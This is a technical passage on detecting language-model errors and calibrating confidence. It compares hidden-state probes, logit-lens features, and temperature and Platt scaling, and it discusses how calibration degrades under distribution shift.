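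Real output matrices can come close to having a null space. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) calculates the singular values of GPT-2 Small's output matrix, which turns 768 hidden numbers into 50,257 logits. Singular values measure how strongly the matrix amplifies each of 768 perpendicular directions. They drop close to zero at around the 755th, so about a dozen directions barely affect the logits directly. Rounding can make changes along these directions impossible to recover. If the matrix multiplies a change by 0.001 and rounding shifts the logits by 0.01, the estimate of that change can be off by 10.

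These nearly invisible directions still influence confidence through layer normalisation, which divides the hidden state by its standard deviation just before the final linear layer. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer that write large values into them. This increases the standard deviation, so normalisation shrinks every other component and brings the logits closer together. Like a higher temperature applied to that one input, this makes the probabilities more even but rarely changes the predicted token.

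To test this explanation, they fixed individual neurons at their average values and measured the change in the model's loss, once with normalisation working as usual and once with its divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant greatly reduced this change for six of the neurons in question, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found similar neurons in several other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

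### From all the logits to one number

For language models, the larger reductions occur before and after the final linear layer. Consider a model with 32 layers and 4,096 hidden numbers per position that answers a multiple-choice question with a 200-token prompt:

| Stage | Numbers kept | What this step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at all layers and positions | 26,214,400 | – |
| Final hidden state at the last position | 4,096 | Earlier layers and positions |
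| All logits | 128,000 | Nothing, with full column rank |
| All probabilities | 128,000 | A constant shared by all logits |
| Rescaled probabilities of the four options | 4 | All other tokens |
| Largest probability | 1 | The other options, and which option came first |
| Score after Platt scaling | 1 | Nothing, if the slope isn't zero |

These counts don't measure information about correctness, because one discarded number might matter a great deal even if millions of the others are irrelevant.

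Rescaling the option probabilities to sum to 1 discards their original total. Suppose the letters A to D together have a probability of 0.98 for one question and 0.02 for another. If A gets 70% of the total in both cases, it scores 0.70 in both. But in the second case the model would probably have written something other than an option letter, perhaps because none of the options fits.

Keeping only the highest probability discards how the rest is spread across the other options. The lists 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16 both receive a score of 0.50, although only the first has a close runner-up. The score also doesn't show which option received the highest probability. If a model favours A regardless of the question, an answer of A with a score of 0.70 is less reliable than an answer of C with the same score.

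For longer answers, averaging the tokens' log-probabilities also hides which token had a low probability.

The first reduction in the table discards the path to the final hidden state. Eusebi and colleagues trace this path by adding up part of what each layer contributes to the hidden state at the answer position. Suppose one number in the hidden state starts at 0 and receives updates of +1, +1 and +1 for one question and +3, −2 and +2 for another. Both paths end at 3, but the second reverses direction along the way. One of their measures divides the distance between start and end by the total length of the path, which gives 1 for the first path and 3/7, or 0.43, for the second. They found that right and wrong answers with the same maximum softmax probability tended to differ on such measures.

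### Does the last hidden state identify the prompt?

A mathematical result seems to conflict with the idea that discarding earlier layers and positions loses information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, two different prompts almost never give a language model the same hidden state at the last position. If they never do, the model is injective, and the last hidden state determines the prompt. The prompt determines every other hidden state, because the model always processes the same text in the same way.

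The proof has three steps:

1. For any two prompts, the distance between their last hidden states depends smoothly on the model's parameters, in a sense that mathematicians call real-analytic. The squared distance is then either zero for all parameter values or zero only on a set so thin that random parameters have no chance of landing in it.
2. For every pair of prompts, some choice of parameters gives them different states. This rules out the possibility that the distance is always zero, so a randomly initialised model gives the two prompts different states with probability one.
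3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the range of possible parameters, but it can't squeeze a region of positive volume into the thin set. The result therefore still holds after any finite number of training steps.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions, such as GELU, and step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone could build a model for which the result fails, for example by giving two tokens the same initial representation.

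Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that matched in any of the models they tested. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a match was 0.000001. They also found no matches when they stored the model's weights with only 4 bits each. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that rounding the hidden states, instead of the weights, to 8 bits per value produced no matches, but rounding them to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers.

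The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. A hidden state with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more 4,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a hidden state. Most of these prompts would be gibberish, which is one reason tests on ordinary text find no matches.

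Recovering a prompt is also much harder than proving that only one prompt fits. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm needs the hidden states at every position. It searches for a first token that reproduces the first state, then repeats this for each later position. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, averaging 28 seconds each. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave designing an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes whether a single correct answer exists from how hard it is to compute.

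Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the cause. This is true of information about the text, but we can infer little from it about whether an answer is correct. Suppose a hidden state identifies the question "When was this composer born?" and the answer "1931". Someone who recovered both exactly would still need a record of the composer's birth date to tell whether the answer is right.

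Uniqueness is also a weak standard. With exact real numbers, the same kind of proof would show that different prompts almost never have the same maximum softmax probability. So in theory, the distant decimal places of a single confidence score could identify the prompt, but nobody could use those digits to detect errors.

### Information that a simple rule can use

Mutual information counts everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. Xu and colleagues propose a measure that depends on which prediction rules the observer can use. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of allowed rules. The usable information in $X$ about $Y$ is

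$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the lowest average log-loss that any allowed rule can reach without $X$, and the second is the lowest with $X$. If every rule is allowed, the result equals ordinary mutual information.

Their main example is an encrypted message. The encrypted text has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But an ordinary reader can predict almost nothing from it. Decryption increases the information that reader can use, so usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this is consistent with the original inequality, because processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any.

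The same thing can happen inside a hidden state. Suppose two numbers in it are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the answer is right exactly when they match. Together they carry one bit of information about correctness. But a linear probe can't use any of it, because neither number alone is informative about correctness and no weighted sum separates the matching pairs from the others. Multiplying the two numbers gives +1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one, so a linear probe given the product makes no errors.

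An earlier layer can be more useful to a linear probe than the last one, even if the earlier layer's values could be computed exactly from the last hidden state. Later layers may have combined the relevant numbers in a way that the probe can't undo.

Usable information also explains why calibration helps even though it adds no mutual information. A doctor who takes scores at face value will trust an answer scored 0.95 too much if such answers are right only 80% of the time. Platt scaling can correct the score to 0.80, but it can't recover the information that distinguished two answers before they received the same score.

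Temperature scaling has more information than Platt scaling because it receives the whole list of logits. If the language model's unembedding matrix has full column rank, that list determines the final hidden state. But temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every input, so it can't learn, for instance, that a certain pattern of logits is typical of false legal citations.

Matrix scaling can give each logit its own weight, but for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens it would need more than 16 billion parameters. A linear probe on a final hidden state with 4,096 values needs only 4,097 parameters, one weight for each value and an offset.

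What a probe finds also depends on how researchers train it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied incorrect maths solutions from Qwen3, an open model that writes out its reasoning. They restarted the model from various points in each solution to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In some solutions it could from every point they checked, but in others one step partway through had made a right answer very unlikely.

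They then trained two probes on hidden states from the same layers. The first learned to predict whether the final answer was right. The second also learned to predict, for wrong solutions, how often the restarted model succeeded. When comparing a recoverable and an unrecoverable solution in the 8-billion-parameter model, the first probe scored the unrecoverable one higher in 76% of pairs, and the second did so in only 40%. The probes' training differed in other ways, so the labels alone may not explain the reversal.

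## Do hidden states reveal errors that confidence scores miss?

Classifiers trained on hidden states can often pick out wrong answers that a model gave with high confidence, but their gain over confidence scores varies widely. In the largest comparison below, the gain over the maximum softmax probability ranged from slightly less than zero to more than 20 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from the labelled examples used to train these classifiers, which a raw confidence score doesn't use. The gain also often disappears when the classifiers are tested on kinds of questions they weren't trained on.

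### Training a correctness probe

The simplest correctness probe has the same form as Platt's curve, with the whole hidden state $h$ in place of a single score:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

An engineer freezes the model, runs it on labelled questions and stores one hidden state per answer. The engineer then fits the weights $w$ and offset $b$ by minimising log-loss, and penalises large weights to limit overfitting because there may be more weights than examples.

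The labels for multiple-choice tests can come from an answer key, but free-form answers need a judge. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers to trivia questions with the accepted ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead fed models answers that a dataset had already labelled correct or incorrect, so its probes classify text that the models did not write.

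The engineer must also choose a token position and a layer. Eusebi and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the logits for its answer letter. Cho and colleagues used the last token of the answer. They tried every layer and usually found the best one in the second half of the network, such as layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2-7B. In Mistral-7B, the probe was close to chance at the input and had an AUROC of about 0.9 at layer 23 of 32.

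If an engineer picks the best of 32 layers by their scores on the test data, the winning score will overstate how well that layer performs, so the engineer should use separate validation data to choose the layer. Answers to the same question also shouldn't be split between the training and test data, because a probe trained on one answer may recognise the question when tested on another. Cho and colleagues divided their data into five parts, kept all answers to a question in the same part, and tested on each part in turn.

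### Following the answer through the layers

Eusebi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison between a probe and the maximum softmax probability. They tested nine instruction-tuned models of 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on five tasks of 10,000 four-option questions each. The tasks were MMLU, reading comprehension (CosmosQA), predicting how an everyday situation continues (HellaSwag), choosing a reply in a dialogue (HaluDial) and choosing a summary of a document (HaluSum).

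The path that Eusebi and colleagues trace through a model consists of updates $m_\ell$, which a small network in each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds to the hidden state. After layer $\ell$ the path has reached $s_\ell = m_1 + \dots + m_\ell$. Instead of the hidden states themselves, their probe receives eleven measures of the path's shape at every layer. These include the size of the update relative to the average, whether it points the same way as the previous one, and whether it points towards the end of the path. One measure is the cosine of the angle between an update and the path so far,

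$$\cos(m_\ell, s_{\ell-1}) = \frac{m_\ell \cdot s_{\ell-1}}{\|m_\ell\|\,\|s_{\ell-1}\|}$$

If the path so far is (3, 0) and the next update is (−1, 0), the cosine between them is −1, so the layer partly reverses what earlier layers did.

Two of the eleven measures are numerically identical, which leaves ten per layer, or 280 features for a model with 28 layers. The probe also receives each feature multiplied by the maximum softmax probability, so that an abrupt turn can count for more when the model is confident. Many of the resulting 560 inputs get a weight of zero because the fit penalises nonzero weights.

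For each model and task, they trained a separate probe on 65% of the questions, used 15% to choose the penalty's strength, and tested on the remaining 20%. They also trained a more flexible probe on the full hidden states of all layers, as a guide to how much a probe could find. The table shows AURC multiplied by 100.

| Task and model | Maximum softmax probability | Path probe | Full hidden-state probe |
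|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| Summaries, DeepSeek-67B | 31.4 | 11.3 | 8.5 |
| Summaries, Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3 | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| Dialogue, Qwen2.5-72B | 17.0 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 50.5 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-14B | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| MMLU, DeepSeek-67B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Reading, Qwen2.5-72B | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Reading, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

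The path probe beat the maximum softmax probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On summaries it gained between 10 and 21 points, with more than 20 for three of the nine models. On reading comprehension the gain never reached one point. The probe did worse for three models on reading comprehension and for DeepSeek-67B on MMLU, by 0.2 points or less each time. Each result comes from a single split of the data, so differences this small may be due to chance.

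A small absolute reduction in AURC can still matter when the model makes few errors. For Qwen2.5-72B on reading comprehension, the probe cut AURC by only 0.8 points, but this was a reduction of over 40%.

Eusebi and colleagues report that gains were largest where the maximum softmax probability did worst. This is partly because the gain is the baseline's AURC minus the probe's, so a baseline AURC of 1.5 can't produce a gain of 20. They also report that the path probe matched or beat the full hidden-state probe in 24 combinations, but their figures show that it did at least as well in only ten and was less than one point worse in the other 14. On summaries it was always worse, by 3 to 14 points, so the shape of the path leaves out much of what the hidden states contain.

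The study's title mentions calibrated uncertainty, but the study measures only how well the probe ranks errors above correct answers. Its training method gives errors and correct answers equal total weight, which distorts the probe's probabilities. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong. An answer with no features that make an error more or less likely than usual has a 0.10 chance of being wrong, but a probe trained this way would put it at 0.50. Platt scaling can correct this because its offset can subtract $\ln 9$ from the log-odds of an error, whereas temperature scaling leaves 0.50 unchanged.

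### Answers with equal confidence

A probe can rank answers better overall without being able to tell correct from incorrect answers that have the same confidence score. To test for this ability, Eusebi and colleagues sorted answers into narrow ranges of maximum softmax probability and computed AUROC within each range. The maximum softmax probability scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 in every range except the highest, as expected when the scores barely differ. The probe did better in nearly all ranges on all five tasks, so it used information that the maximum softmax probability lacks.

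They also compared two MMLU answers from Qwen2.5-14B, one right and one wrong, that both had a confidence of about 0.97. In the first third of the layers, the wrong answer's path already pointed unusually strongly in its final direction, while the right answer's path did not, so the wrong answer seems to have been set early.

One pair can't establish a general rule, and the pattern differed between tasks. When the same model chose the wrong summary, its hidden states tended to show large updates in the last quarter of the network that departed from their earlier path. On reading comprehension, the signs of error were weaker and more spread out, and the strongest was a sideways drift around the middle layers.

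They also paired 100 of Llama-3.2-3B's confident errors with correct answers of almost equal confidence and looked at which features separated them. They used only pairs that the probe classified correctly, and from those chose the pairs with the widest gap in the probe's scores. The comparison therefore explains how the probe succeeds but doesn't measure how often it does.

### Two averages and a few dimensions

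Cho and colleagues used probes to study a somewhat different question, whether a model represents false answers differently from true ones when it reads them. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about misconceptions, each with both correct and incorrect answers. A probe therefore can't succeed merely by learning which questions are hard. Answer length didn't explain the results either, since a probe that used only length had an AUROC of 0.54.

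Across 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, probes on the hidden state had AUROCs between 0.80 (GPT-2) and 0.97 (Llama-3.2-3B).

To find out how many dimensions the signal needs, they used partial least squares, which looks for the directions in which hidden states and labels vary together most strongly. Performance peaked at two to eight dimensions in every model and then fell. In GPT-2, it dropped from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. The extra dimensions may still contain information, but with limited labels, each one also gives the probe more noise to fit. The penalised probe on GPT-2's whole hidden state reached 0.80, so three dimensions may not hold the entire signal.

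Within the small subspace, a very simple rule worked about as well as a trained classifier. Average the hidden states of the correct answers to get $\mu_c$ and those of the incorrect ones to get $\mu_i$. The score of a new answer depends only on its distance from each average:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|}}{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|} + e^{-\|x-\mu_i\|}}$$

An answer at a distance of 2 from the average for correct answers and 3 from the average for incorrect ones gets a score of 0.73. On GPT-2, the score reached an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labelled answers and 0.76 with 100. The score is not inherently calibrated, because multiplying every hidden-state value by ten would push scores towards 0 and 1 without adding evidence.

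Cho and colleagues also tested whether the models use this signal. They added a multiple of the probe's weights to Qwen2-7B's hidden states while it answered TruthfulQA questions. Shifting the states towards "correct" lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 61%. Shifts in random directions changed it by less than one point. The probe's direction therefore affects the model's answers, but much less than one might expect from an AUROC of 0.94 for the same model.

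The probes easily beat measures based on the model's output. The table compares their AUROCs on TruthfulQA with those of P(True), token entropy (the entropy of the next-token probabilities) and semantic entropy (how much several sampled texts differ in meaning).

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
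| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

TruthfulQA is close to a worst case for these output measures. If a model has learned a popular misconception, it gives the false answer with high probability and repeats it across samples. On three more ordinary datasets (science questions, everyday knowledge and fact checking), P(True) from Qwen2-7B scored between 0.93 and 0.95, and the distance rule scored between 0.91 and 0.97. Cho and colleagues therefore do not claim that hidden states beat outputs in general.

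The setting also favours the probe over semantic entropy, which was designed for answers a model generates itself, not for answers supplied to it. False answers supplied to a model may also be easier to detect than the model's own mistakes. Cho and colleagues leave tests on freely generated answers to future work.

### Correcting a score with hidden states

A probe can replace the confidence score, but hidden states can also adjust an existing score. One way is to let the temperature depend on the hidden state, for example through a formula that is always positive:

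$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T(h)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T(h)}}, \qquad T(h) = \ln\bigl(1 + e^{u^\top h + c}\bigr)$$

Unlike the per-input temperature of Tomani and colleagues, $T(h)$ can differ between two inputs with identical logits, so the correction is no longer post-logit. Suppose two yes-or-no answers each have a logit gap of 3, and so a confidence of 0.95. Temperatures of 1 and 3 would give confidences of 0.95 and 0.73. The answers stay the same, but their ranking by confidence can now change even with two classes.

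However, no temperature can lower the probability of the chosen answer below 0.5 with two options, or below 0.25 with four. Platt's curve with an added term for the hidden state has no such floor:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(as + w^\top h + b)$$

If $as + b$ is 3 and the hidden state contributes −5, the result is $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12. When the hidden-state weights $w$ are 0, this is ordinary Platt scaling. The correction by Chen and colleagues also used a hidden state, choosing one of eight isotonic curves based on the model's top-layer representation.

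Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, built a correction of this kind for tool calls, the commands that a language model writes to run other software. A wrong call may only return the wrong tennis player's record, or it may delete a user's files. Their method has three steps:

1. Multiply the hidden states of every intermediate layer by the model's output matrix and take the top token at each position. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a draft of the tool call at each layer.
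2. Use a separate language model to measure how similar each draft is to the final call.
3. Train a classifier on these similarities and on the product of the final call's token probabilities, leaving out tokens that only format the call.

The method is based on the idea that a prediction that forms gradually over many layers may deserve more trust than one that changes abruptly near the end, even if the final probabilities are the same. It uses the output matrix to compute intermediate predictions, but it isn't post-logit, because those predictions come from hidden states that the final logits don't determine in any simple way.

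They trained on 1,500 calls that three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made to 50 tools, and tested on 750. The baselines learned from the same 1,500 labels but corrected only the raw confidence, using a histogram or a smooth curve. Their own method also used the intermediate layers but did not calibrate notably better. On Llama-3-8B, the raw confidence had a calibration error of 0.184, which the histogram reduced to 0.041 and the smooth curve to 0.039. Their method reached 0.037 with logistic regression and 0.040 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

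They made more difference to decisions. Subramani and colleagues scored a correct call as 1, no call as 0 and a wrong call as a loss of $c$, so the system should act only when its confidence exceeds $c/(1+c)$. The random forest scored significantly higher than both baselines on all three models when $c = 1$, and on two of the three when $c = 9$. When $c$ was small, acting almost every time was close to the best policy, and the choice of method made no significant difference.

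### Is the comparison fair?

Eusebi and colleagues gave their probe thousands of labelled answers and compared it with a score that uses none. Applying Platt scaling to that score would use the same labels but leave its ranking unchanged. A fairer rival is a classifier trained on several features of the logits, with the same labels and the same split. For a four-option question, these features could include:

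- the log-probability of each option, in order from A to D
- the gap between the top two options
- the entropy of the four probabilities
- the total probability of the four letters before rescaling

Such a classifier could do much better than the maximum softmax probability without access to hidden states. Take again a model that favours the letter A, and suppose it gives 200 answers a confidence of 0.70. It answers A on 100 of them and gets 50 right, and it answers C on the other 100 and gets 90 right. The maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.5 on these answers, while a classifier that scores C answers higher than A answers has an AUROC of 0.74. A probe on hidden states could learn the same pattern, and its gain would look like evidence that hidden states contain information the logits lack.

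Eusebi and colleagues did not test a trained classifier of this kind. Their test at equal confidence is not a substitute, because it held only the largest probability fixed. It is unknown how much of the gain on summaries would remain in a comparison with such a classifier.

Liu and colleagues came closer to a fair test. They tested six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on TriviaQA trivia questions and MMLU. From each layer they computed logit-lens features, such as the entropy of the probabilities and the rank of the token the model finally chose. They then trained one random forest on the final layer's features and another on those of the earlier layers, using the same labels. The forest trained on the earlier layers had a higher AUROC for every model.

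This is direct evidence that intermediate layers help, but it isn't conclusive. The earlier layers supplied many times more features than the final layer. In the classifier that used all layers, the most important features for trivia questions were the final layer's entropy and the log-probability it gave to the chosen token, neither of which requires hidden states. A cleaner test would add the earlier layers to the final one and measure the improvement.

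Raw hidden states gave weaker results. The table gives the AUROC of random forests trained on logit-lens features from all layers and of those trained on the hidden state of the best-performing single layer.

| Model | Trivia, logit lens | Trivia, hidden state | MMLU, logit lens | MMLU, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
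| Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, classifiers on hidden states had a lower AUROC than those on logit-lens features in 11 of 12 comparisons, often by more than 0.1. Liu and colleagues write that the hidden-state classifiers did nearly as well, which is roughly true only of their accuracy. One likely reason for the gap is that the classifiers use decision trees, which split on one number at a time, while the signal that Cho and colleagues found is a direction, a weighted sum of many hidden numbers. The hidden state also came only from one layer and the first token of the answer.

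Asking a model how confident it is sometimes works about as well as using its hidden states to detect errors. On trivia questions, the confidence that Llama-3-8B stated as a number had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.79 for the logit-lens classifier. For Llama-2-13B, however, stated confidence was close to chance.

Subramani and colleagues compared logistic regression on all their features with logistic regression on raw confidence alone, which is Platt scaling with a penalty on large weights. The two performed comparably, so most of the benefit came from learning how to use the confidence score. The random forest improved when it was given the intermediate layers, but it did extremely badly with confidence alone, so it should be compared with the smooth curve, the best method that uses only confidence. The forest did better than the curve at medium risk, but its advantage was less consistent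 elsewhere.

How much hidden states seem to add depends on the strength of the baseline's classifier as well as its inputs. Subhnil and colleagues studied Qwen3's written reasoning, comparing a hidden-state probe with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or revised its work and where the final answer appeared. They decided in advance that the probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best such baseline by 0.05 in AUROC. The probe reached 0.81 for both the 4- and the 8-billion-parameter model, while the text classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The lead was statistically clear but too small to meet their standard. A logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse, so using it as the baseline would have made the hidden states look more valuable.

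Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the prediction, so the probe wasn't merely measuring those eleven features.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can predict errors by recognising hard questions. This helps a system decide which questions to pass to a person, but it doesn't help it choose between answers to the same question. If a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, a probe that has learned only difficulty gives both the right and wrong solutions a score of 0.6.

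Eusebi and colleagues probe the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so their results don't show whether the probes detect a difficult question or a flaw in the answer. Cho and colleagues distinguish the two by using paired answers, at least for text supplied to the model.

Subhnil and colleagues examined which wrong solutions a probe trained on hidden states misses. The probe was well calibrated overall on new problems, even before temperature scaling. But for the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave a score of at least 0.5 to 47% of the wrong solutions in which the model could still have reached the right answer from every point they checked. The figure was 81% for wrong solutions in which one step had made a right answer very unlikely, and about as high for problems the model could hardly ever solve. These misses hardly affected overall calibration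 because wrong solutions were a minority. The probe therefore had the same basic weakness as other calibrated scores, even though it was trained on hidden states.

They also trained probes to find the step at which a solution went wrong. That step tends to come late, typically about 70% of the way through for the smaller model, so a rule that always predicts a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length was hard to beat. A probe trained specifically for this purpose failed to beat it in all ten runs, though an average of five probes did beat it in one of two versions of the training. The signal may be stronger than these results suggest, because the labels came from only a few restarts at each step and, for about half of the solutions, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier one.

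### Failure on new kinds of question

Probes often stop working on questions from a dataset they weren't trained on. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on the three more ordinary datasets. They then trained other probes, each on several datasets, and tested each one on a dataset it had not seen. The table shows AUROC, and the last two columns are averages over the three datasets.

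| Model | TruthfulQA itself | New dataset, trained on TruthfulQA only | New dataset, trained on several others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Probes trained directly on the new datasets worked well with all but the smallest models, so the signal was present there, but in a different direction. Training on several datasets, which favours a direction they share, helped all five instruction-tuned models but hardly helped the three GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models are both smaller than the others and not instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from this study which difference matters.

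On HaluEval, a dataset of invented answers to questions about a passage, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which means they tended to rank false answers above true ones. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Cho and colleagues attribute this gap to the two probes' directions being almost perpendicular, but that alone would not normally push a score far below 0.5. They also mention another possible explanation, that the property marking a misconception as false in TruthfulQA is associated with true answers in HaluEval.

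Eusebi and colleagues found a similar limit. In preliminary tests, they left one task out of the path probe's training and then tested the probe on that task. It beat the maximum softmax probability for only some combinations of model and task. This is consistent with their earlier finding that summaries and reading comprehension have different warning signs.

The tool-call classifier generalized better than the TruthfulQA probes. Subramani and colleagues trained it 50 times, each time leaving out one tool and testing on that tool alone. The classifier lost its advantage over the two baselines that used only confidence, but it still matched them, even though they had trained on examples of every tool. Its inputs still included the raw confidence, which may be why it didn't fall to chance as the probes did.

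Probes also transfer poorly between models. When Cho and colleagues applied a GPT-2 probe to the next larger GPT-2 model, its AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on that model under the same conditions. Probes applied in the opposite direction, or between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, did no better than chance.

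## When does a fitted correction stop being valid?

A fitted correction stays valid only while answers with a given score are right as often as they were in the calibration set. A change to the model, the prompt or the scoring method can alter how often those answers are right, and a change in the questions can do so even if the model stays the same.

In an earlier example, a two-class model gave every answer a logit gap of 3, and 80% of the answers were right. A temperature of 2.16 lowered the confidence from 0.95 to 0.80. Suppose a company now uses the same model on a new kind of document. The gap is still 3, but only 60% of the answers are right. The corrected score stays at 0.80, while the temperature that would give 0.60 is

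$$T = \frac{3}{\ln(0.6/0.4)} = \frac{3}{\ln 1.5} \approx 7.4$$

The logits give no indication of the value 7.4, because they are the same as before. Finding it requires labelled answers from the new domain, or an assumption that relates the new domain to something already measured.

A change to the model is often easier to notice. If an update widens the logit gap from 3 to 5 while accuracy stays at 80%, the old temperature gives a confidence of 0.91, and the temperature needed to bring it back to 0.80 is 3.6. Average confidence jumps on the day of the update, and you can see this without labels.

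### Three ways the data can change

Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but not the right answer to each one. It can still break calibration, because inputs with the same score may differ greatly in difficulty. Of the 1,000 answers scored 0.80 in the earlier example, half were arithmetic (98% right) and half were legal citations (62% right). If citations make up 90% of new questions at that score, accuracy there falls to 65.6%, even though accuracy on each type is unchanged.

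An engineer can correct this without labelling any new questions. Each old labelled answer is weighted by its type's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.2 for arithmetic and 1.8 for citations. A fit to the weighted answers gives 0.656. When the types are unknown, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can supply the weights. Rabanser and Papernot recommend this technique, called importance weighting, as one response to shift. It requires that each type's accuracy is unchanged and that the calibration set contains every type. Weighting cannot help if the new questions concern tax law and the old set had none. Uneven weights also reduce precision, so these 1,000 answers are only as informative as roughly 610 equally weighted ones.

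In label shift, the share of each class changes, but the inputs within each class look the same. Suppose an engineer calibrates a disease detector on patients of whom half are ill, and a clinic then uses it on patients of whom 10% are ill. By Bayes' rule, the clinic needs to multiply each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescale the results to sum to one. A score of 0.80 for "ill" becomes 0.31. The adjustment subtracts $\ln 9$ from the log-odds, so the correction needs an offset like Platt's.

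The new share need not come from labels either. If the detector flagged 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones in the calibration set, and now flags 27% of everyone, then the share $q$ of ill patients satisfies

$$0.9q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.27, \qquad q = 0.10$$

The estimate will be wrong if patients at the new clinic have milder disease, because the detector will then flag fewer than 90% of those who are ill.

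In concept shift, the correct answer to the same input changes. For example, a government raises a tax threshold, and a model keeps giving the old figure. The question, the model's answer and its score are the same as last month's, but the answer is now wrong. No method can detect this change from unlabelled data.

Real changes often mix these three, and unlabelled data alone can't show which assumption holds.

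### A fixed temperature on damaged images

In the standard experiment, from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted temperatures on ordinary validation data and then tested image classifiers on 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. They also tested a network that predicts ad clicks, replacing some of its input categories with random ones to simulate change over time. The table shows the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE over the shifted test sets.

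| Test | No correction | Temperature | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 |
| ImageNet | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |

On images, the old temperature still helped, but much of the calibration error returned. ECE was 0.180 or more on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets. These were not necessarily the most heavily corrupted sets, but Ovadia and colleagues also found that the error after temperature scaling rose significantly as corruption got stronger. Ensembles stayed better calibrated on the images, probably because separately trained networks disagree more about unfamiliar images, which lowers their average confidence, while a fixed temperature doesn't adjust to them.

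On ad clicks, temperature scaling was worse than no correction. A fitted temperature below 1 could explain this. If the network was slightly underconfident on validation data, the fit would have sharpened its probabilities, and sharper probabilities do more damage once accuracy falls. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which describes open models for making decisions, reports that many of the temperatures fitted for its trained Qwen models were below 1. Its developers raised all of these to 1 to avoid sharpening, which leaves an underconfident model underconfident.

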